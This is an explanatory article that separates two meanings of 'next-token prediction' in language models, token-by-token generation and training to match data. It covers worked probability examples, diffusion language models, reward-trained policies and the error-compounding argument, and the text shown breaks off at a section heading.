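# One token at a time, trained to match the data: two features of language models and the claims that rest on each

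## What do "one token at a time" and "trained to match the data" each mean?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini process and generate text as tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the model by adjusting its billions of numerical parameters until it assigns high probability to the text in an enormous collection, or corpus, much of it from the internet. To generate new text, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again.

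People often say that a language model is "just predicting the next token". This can mean that the model generates text one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. It can also mean that training rewarded the model for giving high probability to text that already existed. These are separate features, though they are easy to confuse because most language models have had both at some stage. Claims about how a model generates text need different support from claims about how training shaped it.

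In a 2026 dispute, a journalist and her reader disagreed because they used "next-token predictor" in different senses. Tyler Austin Harper had argued in The Atlantic that language models do not think but make statistical guesses about which word is likely to follow. The journalist, Kelsey Piper, replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that predicting internet text is only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, so the finished chatbot is not simply a next-token predictor. A reader objected below the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that the later training only shifts the distribution of predictions. Both are right on that narrow point, since Piper was talking about what the training rewards and the reader about the form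 of the output.

Scott Alexander took up the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* and argued that the phrase confuses levels. He says next-token prediction shaped the model, but the resulting computation need not look like guessing at tokens, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making all human thoughts about sex. The warning is fair for both senses of the phrase, because neither the order in which tokens come out nor the training target describes what happens inside the network between input and output.

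The technical literature also conflates training and generation under the name "next-token prediction". *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, calls next-token prediction the dominant "training and decoding paradigm", where decoding means turning the model's probabilities into text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, criticize this conflation and argue that the two must be treated separately.

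Next-word prediction goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he produced imitation English by drawing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had people guess the next letter of a printed passage, which involves predicting text without generating it.

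### Writing a probability as a product

Tokens come from a compression procedure, usually byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates it on the string abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, giving dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, which the procedure replaces with e, giving ede. On a large body of English, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several. The example that follows treats each word as one token.

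Suppose a corpus holds only three sentences, all two words long, in these proportions:

| Sentence | Share of the corpus | Probability of the first word | Probability of the second word, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain stops | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| rain continues | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| sun returns | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the shares. "Rain" opens two of the sentences, so its probability as a first word is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Among the sentences that open with "rain", the fraction that continue with "stops" is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583. Multiplying the two columns gives back the share, since 0.60 × 0.583 ≈ 0.35.

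For a sequence of $T$ tokens the same step, repeated, gives the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Researchers call the right-hand side the autoregressive factorization. It follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds for every distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan state formally that for any such distribution, there is a next-token predictor whose output follows that distribution exactly.

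Imagine a hat with a hundred cards in it, 35 of them reading "rain stops", 25 "rain continues" and 40 "sun returns". Somebody draws a card and reads it aloud. The whole sentence was settled before the first word was spoken, but the table of next-word probabilities still describes the speaker accurately. The chance of hearing "rain" first is 0.60, and the chance of "stops" after it is 0.583. A listener who hears only the sentences cannot distinguish the hat from a program that picks one word at a time with those probabilities. The factorization places no restriction on where the distribution came from, so it fits the statistics of a poet who works backwards from the rhyme, a committee or a random number generator equally well.

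Left-to-right order is not mathematically special either. In the toy corpus, we can start with the last word, which is "stops" with probability 0.35, "continues" with 0.25 and "returns" with 0.40. The last word then determines the first, and the three sentences have the same probabilities as before. Shannon had a human subject guess the letter before a known stretch of text. The subject found this much harder than guessing forwards but scored only slightly worse, with 66 of 101 letters right on the first guess compared with 70. Shannon also pointed out that the underlying uncertainty of the text, measured over blocks of any given length, is the same in both directions.

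The chain rule guarantees that a suitable set of next-token probabilities exists. Whether a particular network, trained in a particular way, will compute them is an empirical question that the chain rule does not answer.

### Drawing text one token at a time

Autoregressive sampling uses the factorization to generate text. The program draws a first token from $p(x_1)$, appends it to the input, draws a second from $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$, and continues this way until it draws a special token that marks the end. The method is called "autoregressive" because each output becomes part of the next input.

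In the example, the program draws "rain" with probability 0.60 and "sun" with probability 0.40. After "rain" it writes "stops" with probability 7/12 and "continues" with probability 5/12. After "sun" it can only write "returns". Over many runs the three sentences appear 35%, 25% and 40% of the time, matching their proportions in the corpus. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states more generally that step-by-step drawing gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole sequences. Going one token at a time therefore loses no accuracy if the next-token probabilities are right.

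"One token at a time" refers only to this procedure, which works the same way whether a developer fitted the probabilities to Wikipedia, typed them in by hand, or obtained them some other way.

### Training to match the data

Fitting is where the other feature comes in. Write $q_\theta$ for the model's distribution, with $\theta$ standing for all its parameters, and let the corpus consist of $N$ sequences $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$. The maximum-likelihood objective is to choose the parameters that make the corpus as probable as possible. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the chain rule breaks this into one term for each token:

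$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q_\theta\big(x^{(n)}\big) \;=\; \max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log q_\theta\big(x^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)}_{<t}\big)$$

The right-hand side, which developers actually compute, scores predictions of one token at a time. The left-hand side concerns whole sequences, and the two sides are equal. Aboulalaâ concludes that fitting the distribution over whole sequences is the same task as fitting all the next-token distributions at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs. This already shows that scoring one token at a time doesn't mean training only for the next word. A model whose individual predictions were all correct would also have the right distribution over complete essays.

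In every term of that sum, the tokens to the left, $x^{(n)}_{<t}$, come from the corpus, a practice called teacher forcing. When training reaches the sentence "rain continues", it scores the probability the model gave to "rain" as the first word, and then the probability it gave to "continues" after "rain". The model is given "rain" as the first word even if it might have generated "sun" instead. Shannon's human guessers worked under a similar rule. After a wrong guess they learned the correct letter, so they always made the next guess with the true text in front of them. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions a practical advantage of teacher forcing, which is that a computer can score all the positions in a passage in parallel because the true text is available in advance.

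Generation differs here because the model's input includes its own earlier output. Maximum-likelihood training involves no generation. A developer could train a model this way and use it only to measure how surprising various documents are, without ever generating a token.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

In what sense does this training "match" the data? Statisticians treat the corpus as a sample from a data distribution $p$, the probability distribution from which the training text supposedly came. Averaged over that distribution, the training loss is the cross-entropy:

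$$H(p, q_\theta) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q_\theta(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use the standard way of splitting this quantity in two:

$$H(p, q_\theta) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}$$

The first part, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The second part is the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q_\theta$ generally changes its value. Since training can change only the second part, minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing this KL divergence.

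The toy corpus makes this concrete. Its entropy is

$$-(0.35\log_2 0.35 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.40\log_2 0.40) \approx 1.56 \text{ bits}$$

About 0.97 of the 1.56 bits is uncertainty about the first word, and the remaining 0.59 comes from not knowing what follows "rain". An untrained model that gives even odds to "rain" and "sun", and then to "stops" and "continues" after "rain", assigns the three sentences probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Its cross-entropy is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.60 bits, so its KL divergence from the data is about 0.04 bits. Training can remove those 0.04 bits but cannot push the loss below 1.56. Even a perfect model would often be wrong about the next word, because both "rain" and "sun" occur in the same position in the corpus.

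These numbers can also be understood in terms of compression, without reference to prediction. Entropy is the lowest average number of bits per sentence that any code for the corpus can reach. Mazor and colleagues use a standard coding method to turn a model into a compressor whose average code length exceeds the entropy by no more than the KL divergence plus 2 bits. A model that closely matches its data can therefore compress that data well, even if it is never used to generate text.

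With real text the match is never exact, and developers would not want a model to match the corpus exactly. Aboulalaâ points out that a model that reproduced the corpus frequencies perfectly would give zero probability to any passage not already in the corpus. A network is useful because it makes similar predictions in similar contexts, so what it learns from one passage carries over to passages that nobody has written yet. In general, no setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. Training then moves the model toward the closest distribution it can represent, as measured by KL divergence. Developers call a model trained only in this way, on a large corpus, a base model.

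### Choosing the token is a separate decision

Suppose training on the toy corpus has succeeded completely, so that the model's probabilities are those in the table. These probabilities alone don't determine what it will write, since something else has to use them to choose words. Aboulalaâ warns against the expression "predict the next best word" because the model outputs the entire distribution, and picking a word from it is a separate decision problem.

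One obvious rule, called greedy decoding, is to take the most likely token every time. On the toy model it picks "rain" (0.60 against 0.40) and then "stops" (0.583 against 0.417). But "rain stops" has probability 0.35, while "sun returns" has 0.40. Greedy decoding misses the most likely sentence because the 0.60 for "rain" is the combined probability of two sentences, each less likely than "sun returns". If the program worked from right to left on the same distribution, the greedy rule would choose "returns" and then "sun", and so find the most likely sentence.

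Other rules give other results:

- Sampling directly from the model's probabilities produces each sentence in its corpus proportion.
- Beam search keeps several partial sentences alive at once. With two of them it holds on to both "rain" and "sun", compares the completed sentences, and returns "sun returns".
- Temperature reshapes the probabilities before each draw by raising them to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of one half, "rain stops" comes out about 46% of the time, "sun returns" 31% and "rain continues" 23%, so the order of the top two has flipped.

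All of these use the same trained model, and the training objective prescribes none of them. That is a reason to resist the survey of alternatives to next-token prediction when it lists greedy decoding among the weaknesses "downstream of" the objective. Maximum likelihood rewards accurate probabilities and does not require a model to output the most probable token or sentence. For long texts, the most probable sequence is atypical. Aboulalaâ compares it to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. The most probable text under a model tends to be bland and repetitive, which is why beam search has fallen out of favour for open-ended writing.

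It is not entirely clear how much greedy decoding matters in practice. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes it as still widely used and cites a technical report on Google's Gemini, while *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that people rarely use it with large language models. The two may be referring to different uses. Either way, "trained to match the data" describes the model's probabilities, not the text a product emits. With greedy decoding, the perfectly trained toy model writes "rain stops" every time, even though that sentence makes up barely a third of the corpus.

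### Four questions to ask of any system

Most chatbots get further training after the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers then describe the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given the situation. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The model still writes one token at a time, but this training rewards high-scoring outputs rather than resemblance to existing text.

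A two-way division between generation and training is too coarse to describe such systems, because teacher-forced maximum likelihood bundles together a source of sequences and a standard for scoring them, and a developer can change either one. Four questions separate what "next-token prediction" lumps together:

1. **In what order does the system emit tokens?** Most chatbots go from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts from hidden tokens and fills in many positions on each pass.
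2. **Whose sequences does it train on?** Under teacher forcing they come from the corpus. In RL fine-tuning they typically come from the current model itself, and researchers call this on-policy training.
3. **What does the training reward?** Maximum likelihood rewards probability placed on the corpus. RL fine-tuning rewards whatever the scorer measures, such as a correct answer or a reader's approval.
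4. **How does the operator draw outputs?** Plain sampling, a lowered temperature, greedy decoding and beam search can each get different text from the same parameters.

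## Can a language model have one feature without the other?

Writing from left to right and learning to match existing text are separate features, and a program can have either one without the other. Qwen2.5 7B, a base model of about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, has both. iLLaDA, a model of similar size from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, learned from ordinary text but fills in many positions at a time. Some game-playing programs choose actions one after another, each depending on the ones before, but learn only from the score. RL-D², a method developed mainly at Google, produces programs with neither feature. They fill in a sequence of game moves in no fixed order and also learn only from the score.

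| | Learned by matching existing sequences | Learned from reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones | Base models such as Qwen2.5 7B | Game-playing policies that choose one action after another; the controller in early neural architecture search |
| Many positions at a time, in no fixed order | Masked diffusion language models such as iLLaDA | RL-D² policies for Atari games and simulated football |

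Most finished chatbots fall partly in each column because of their RL fine-tuning. The systems in the right column produce game moves or network designs, not prose.

### Learning to fill in blanks

A masked diffusion language model learns by restoring hidden words. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure for iLLaDA. For each training passage, the program draws a masking ratio $r$ at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability $r$. When $r$ is near 0 almost all of the passage is visible, and when it is near 1 the page is almost empty. The network receives the passage with its gaps, $\tilde{x}$, and gives a probability distribution for every hidden token, using the visible tokens on both sides. The training loss is

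$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log q_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Only hidden tokens count toward the loss, and the factor $1/r$ compensates for their smaller number at low masking ratios. BERT, a Google model from 2018, also learned by filling in blanks, but at a fixed masking ratio. Varying the ratio trains iLLaDA on text at every stage from fully hidden to nearly complete, all of which it needs to handle when generating text.

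The loss looks unlike the next-token objective, but the toy corpus of three two-word sentences shows how close they are. For a two-word sentence, averaging over all values of $r$ gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big[-\log q(x_1) - \log q(x_2\mid x_1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[-\log q(x_2) - \log q(x_1 \mid x_2)\big]$$

The two brackets apply the chain rule forwards and backwards, respectively. The same calculation works for longer passages, where the loss equals the average over every order of uncovering the tokens one by one. A ten-token passage has about 3.6 million such orders, including left-to-right. If all the probabilities are right, every order gives the same total, so the lowest possible loss on the toy corpus is 1.56 bits, the same as for an ordinary language model.

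An imperfect network can give the same sentence different probabilities in different orders, and the loss is then a bound on the log-likelihood instead of the log-likelihood itself. Suppose that for "rain stops" the forward predictions multiply to 0.35 and the backward ones to 0.25. A program that tosses a coin to choose the order will write the sentence with probability 0.30, or 1.74 bits. The loss is the average of the two orders' negative log-likelihoods, 1.51 and 2 bits, which is 1.76. The average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the loss is never below the model's true negative log-likelihood. Lowering the loss therefore raises the minimum probability guaranteed for the training text, so this is still training to match the data, though slightly indirectly. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, likewise describes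 iLLaDA's predecessor LLaDA as optimizing a likelihood bound and not the exact likelihood.

### Writing by repeated unmasking

To generate text, iLLaDA's program adds a block of masks after the prompt and runs the network, which predicts a token for every mask. The program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the other positions masked. It then runs the network again on the updated text, and repeats this until the block is full. If the block contains an end token, the program stops. Otherwise it adds another block.

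The number of passes matters because the network predicts each hidden position separately. Suppose a perfectly trained model of the toy corpus uncovers both words in a single pass. It draws each word with the right probabilities, but it draws them independently. "Rain returns" then comes out 24% of the time, "sun stops" 14% and "sun continues" 10%, so almost half the output is sentences that aren't in the corpus. If the program instead uncovers one word, runs the network again and then uncovers the other, only the three real sentences appear, in the right proportions, whichever word it uncovers first.

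In *Continuous diffusion language models*, a history of the field, Dieleman (2026), who helped build some of the early systems, identifies this independence as the obstacle to making such models faster. A model that writes every token in one pass cannot capture any correlation between tokens, however well it has learned the data. Using fewer passes saves time but reduces accuracy. An ordinary autoregressive sampler does not have this trade-off.

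Training on the text on both sides of a gap can help a model recall text backward, which models trained only from left to right often do poorly. According to the survey of discrete diffusion, LLaDA beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order.

### How well do they work?

The original LLaDA had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it was roughly competitive with Meta's LLaMA3 8B. iLLaDA has about the same number of parameters but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Across eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, its base version averages 63.9, compared with 51.1 for LLaDA and 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

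The lead over Qwen is small and uneven. iLLaDA does better on four tests, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks (71.3 against 63.9), and worse on the other four, including both programming tests. Nie and colleagues also chose a scoring rule for multiple-choice questions that suits their model. Where they also report scores under the likelihood bound, those scores are lower, and using them would cut the lead from about 0.6 points to about 0.3. They acknowledge that they did not run a fully matched comparison. Still, iLLaDA used the masked objective throughout training, so its rough parity with Qwen is good evidence that a model can acquire the abilities of a base model without next-token prediction.

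After fine-tuning on instructions, however, Qwen averages 77.1 on a slightly different set of tests and iLLaDA averages 67.1. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the gap is almost 19 points. Nie and colleagues think that most of the difference comes from the reinforcement learning that Qwen received and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible but untested. The two models also had different instruction data, and iLLaDA was already behind on programming before fine-tuning.

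Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, is designed for speed. It has 25.2 billion parameters, uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token, and writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of masks. On each pass, the network predicts all 256 positions. The program keeps the least uncertain predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It stops when the predictions have settled, usually after about 12 passes, with a maximum of 48.

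Because DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, it can replace tokens it has already chosen, whereas in standard masked diffusion a token stays fixed once it is uncovered. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a later paper that builds on DiffusionGemma, explains that accepting a token is binding for only one pass, and that tokens become permanent when the whole block is finished. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the value of $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google built DiffusionGemma, wrote −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1 as its leading answer, but it moved to −15 on the next pass and settled on −25 within five passes, before the user saw any final text.

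How much faster is it? At the launch, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, promised up to four times the speed of ordinary generation and recommended standard Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reported Google's launch figures of 1,107 tokens per second against 303 for a Gemma 4 of the same size, a ratio of about 3.7. The technical report, which came out some weeks later, puts DiffusionGemma at 1,479, nearly five times as fast. It also contains an unusually useful comparison, because the same DiffusionGemma parameters can run in the ordinary way, one token at a time:

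| | DiffusionGemma in blocks | DiffusionGemma one token at a time | Gemma 4, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

On AIME, DiffusionGemma scores 19 points lower than Gemma 4, but the gap shrinks by about 15 points when DiffusionGemma's parameters generate one token at a time. On LiveCodeBench, the gap is 8 points and shrinks by only about 2, so most of it comes from the parameters. Differences in answer length complicate the comparison, because longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems. DiffusionGemma writes about 4,000 tokens per answer in blocks and 5,200 one at a time, while Gemma 4 writes 7,200.

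DiffusionGemma is faster for a single user because a graphics chip serving one user spends most of its time moving the model's parameters out of memory and relatively little time calculating. A pass over 256 positions takes only about three times as long as a pass for one token, and DiffusionGemma gets about 20 finished tokens from it. With many users, the chip is already busy, and beyond about 32 simultaneous requests Gemma 4 produces more text in total than DiffusionGemma. Using few passes also makes the model less reliable, and the DiffusionGemma Team reports that it occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the".

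Other companies have closed models of this type. *Gemini Diffusion* describes Google DeepMind's experimental 2025 model, which roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model, on most programming tests but scored well below it on graduate-level science, with 40.4 against 56.5. The American company Inception Labs released a commercial model, Mercury 2, in February 2026. When Google's team tested it at its high reasoning setting, it scored 91.7 on AIME 2026 and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, above Gemma 4 on both, and 75.2 on GPQA Diamond, below Gemma 4. It generated about 600 tokens per second. Nobody outside Inception Labs knows its size, so the comparison is little help in judging which method is more efficient, but it does show that diffusion doesn't have to lower quality. The largest open diffusion model is probably one from the LLaDA family, which Bie, Cao and colleagues scaled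 to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025).

Since the summer of 2026, some research has returned to an older idea, continuous diffusion, which adds noise to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network instead of swapping the tokens themselves. Researchers had largely abandoned it for language after 2023, when one such model turned out to need 64 times as much computation as an autoregressive one. In October 2026, *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Cuturi, 2026) reported that a continuous model with 1.7 billion parameters beat discrete diffusion on four of six likelihood-based evaluations. Some continuous models minimize the squared distance between the predicted numbers and the true ones instead of using a likelihood objective. They still learn to reproduce existing text, so "trained to match the data" covers more than maximum likelihood.

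### Where the rows of the table blur

DiffusionGemma is autoregressive, but it applies the chain rule to blocks of 256 tokens instead of single tokens. According to Google's developer guide, the network refines a block using context from both directions, then adds the finished block to a fixed history and starts the next. Blocks of one token would give an ordinary language model, and a single block as long as the document would remove the left-to-right order. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) presents blocks as the way to let diffusion models write texts of varying length.

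iLLaDA's operators also choose a block length, and they choose it after training. Nie and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens for most of the tests in which the base model writes out an answer. For one programming test they used a single block of 512, because shorter blocks lowered the score. The same parameters can therefore be more or less autoregressive depending on a setting in the sampling program.

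Ordinary language models can also vary how many tokens they process at once. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together in one pass. Gemma 4 reaches its 303 tokens per second with a version of this technique, compared with 204 without it. The large model still factorizes the text's probability from left to right, but it no longer needs a separate pass for every token.

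DiffusionGemma's origin complicates the other half of its classification. Google made it by converting the finished Gemma 4, which had already gone through next-token training and reinforcement learning. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. DiffusionGemma therefore cannot show that a model can learn language without next-token prediction, but iLLaDA can, because it was trained from scratch.

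A sceptic might go further and call masked diffusion a form of autoregression, since its loss is an average of next-token losses over random orders. The DiffusionGemma Team describes generation with up to 192 passes per block as "roughly any-order autoregressive". Whether this matters depends on the claim. The argument that a model is limited because it must choose each word before the words that follow it does not apply to masked diffusion, which can choose the last word of a sentence first. If the argument is that a model cannot take back a token it has chosen, standard masked diffusion has the same limitation, and DiffusionGemma avoids it only within a block.

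Some models use both procedures for different kinds of output. Transfusion, an example Dieleman mentions, is a single network that predicts text token by token and generates images by diffusion, starting from noise and cleaning up the whole picture over many passes. It writes a caption one token at a time but doesn't produce the picture next to it that way, although it learned to generate both from existing material. In some speech systems, an autoregressive model writes a sequence of tokens that stand for sounds, and a diffusion model turns them into audio. Dieleman thinks that combining the methods is fairly easy, and that the harder problem is that a text token already carries an abstract meaning while a patch of an image or a slice of sound does not.

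### Learning from reward alone

In early neural architecture search, a small network called the controller generated the design of another network one element at a time, for example the size of one layer and then the type of the next. The researchers built and trained each design, and its accuracy was the controller's reward. The controller sampled in the same way as a language model, but it had no corpus of good designs to imitate.

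*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2025) compares autoregressive policies with RL-D², a discrete diffusion policy, on a football simulator. On every turn, the program must choose an action for each player on its team. An autoregressive policy chooses for one player at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. RL-D² starts with every player's action masked and fills them in over several passes. In the full eleven-a-side game, the plain autoregressive policy won about 33% of its matches, while the two versions of RL-D² won 98% and 99%. Another autoregressive system, the Multi-Agent Transformer, won 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest it does so much better than the plain version because it trains with the players in random order. Football players have no natural order, so a fixed order imposes a structure that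 the problem lacks.

The version of RL-D² that won 98% learns with the same fill-in-the-blanks loss as iLLaDA. The difference lies in the sequences it trains on:

1. The current policy generates a batch of action sequences.
2. A second network estimates each sequence's advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average.
3. The program weights each sequence by the exponential of its advantage divided by a temperature.
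4. The policy trains to restore masked actions in these sequences, with the heavily weighted ones counting for more.

If two sequences are equally likely at first and have advantages of +1 and −1, then at a temperature of 1 the weights set the policy's target at 88% for the better one and 12% for the worse. Repeating the cycle moves the policy toward high-scoring play without any examples from human players. A likelihood loss in the code therefore doesn't show that a system imitates anybody. That depends on who produced the sequences and how the program weighted them.

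Another experiment in the same paper belongs elsewhere in the classification. For a DNA design task, Ma and colleagues started with a diffusion model already trained on existing sequences and used reward only to adjust it. Diffusion language models with reinforcement learning follow the same pattern. d1, a 2025 method for improving their reasoning, fine-tunes a model that first learned from text. Nie and colleagues list d1's algorithm among four that developers could apply to iLLaDA. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that work on such methods continued into October 2026.

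Diffusion models need their own RL algorithms because common RL methods compare how probable an output is under the new policy and the old one. An autoregressive model gives that probability exactly. Calculating it exactly for a diffusion model would require adding up the probabilities of every route by which the model could have reached the output, and there are far too many routes to compute. One way to avoid this, which Ma and colleagues use in the other version of RL-D², is to treat each unmasking step as a separate action and compare the probabilities of single steps.

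Reinforcement learning can also change how a diffusion model writes. DiffusionGemma's final training stage rewarded good answers and taught the model to produce them in fewer passes. Its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points, its tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and its answers became almost half as long. In autoregressive models, by contrast, reinforcement learning often lengthens the reasoning.

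Developers have a practical reason not to train general-purpose language models on reward from the start. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens chooses among them more or less at random, so its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in $10^{47}$. Even if millions of answers were acceptable, the model would almost never produce one to reward. By contrast, a controller with a handful of options at each step regularly produces a network that works a little, and a beginner at an Atari game can score points by accident.

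## Does generating one token at a time make errors accumulate?

The best-known argument that it does comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In March 2023 he presented a slide declaring autoregressive language models "doomed". Let $e$ be the probability that any one generated token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

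$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, this is about 0.13. At 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which LeCun made the argument. He granted there that training can reduce $e$ but said it cannot eliminate the problem. The solution, he said, is to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he showed the formula again at a New York University seminar in September 2025 and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

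The algebra is correct, but "doomed" follows from it only if $e$ stops falling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the task length at which the chance of success drops to one half. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, that length is 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

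It is also unclear why generating tokens in order would make errors accumulate. If a model's distribution over whole texts puts 13% of its probability on correct answers, sampling complete answers from that distribution in a single step would also be right 13% of the time. Accuracy depends on how much probability the model puts on wrong answers, and whether that share grows with length. Dropping autoregression doesn't automatically reduce that share. DiffusionGemma, for example, did worse at competition mathematics when it generated text in blocks than when it generated one token at a time.

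### Constant, independent and unrecoverable errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula. The error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun's slides state the independence assumption openly. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he called it a strong one, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

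Independence turns out to matter less than constancy. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has. By the chain rule, and without assuming independence,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

The probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially if the $e_t$ stay above some fixed level, but it need not shrink to zero if they fall fast enough. Suppose $e_t = 0.1/t^2$. The first token then ruins the answer 10% of the time, the second 2.5% and the tenth 0.1%, and the probability of a correct answer stays above 0.84 at any length. Real models may not behave like this, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

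Now suppose the error rate stays constant at 0.01, but the model can repair errors. At each step, an on-track text goes off track with probability 0.01, and an off-track text gets back on track with probability 0.1. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the probability $P$ of being on track satisfies $0.01P = 0.1(1-P)$, which gives $P = 0.1/0.11 \approx 0.91$.

| Length in tokens | On track at the end, no repairs | On track at the end, repair rate 0.1 |
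|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.91 |

The recovery rate of 0.1 is assumed for illustration. Even with repairs, the chance that a 200-token text contains no error is 0.13. That figure matters most for a bank account number or a transcript, where every token has to be right. The right-hand column is a better approximation for a calculation in which the model can notice a mistake and redo a line.

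LeCun could reply that, by definition, a model cannot recover from a token that "exits the tree" of correct answers. That is a fair reading of his wording, but it changes what $e$ means. A mistake that the model later corrects never left the tree, so $e$ should count only tokens after which a correct answer is impossible, and nobody can estimate it by counting visible mistakes. Corrections like this are common. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the writer Gwern's observation that when a model reasons in writing, the probability of error sometimes falls as well as rises.

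### Exposure bias

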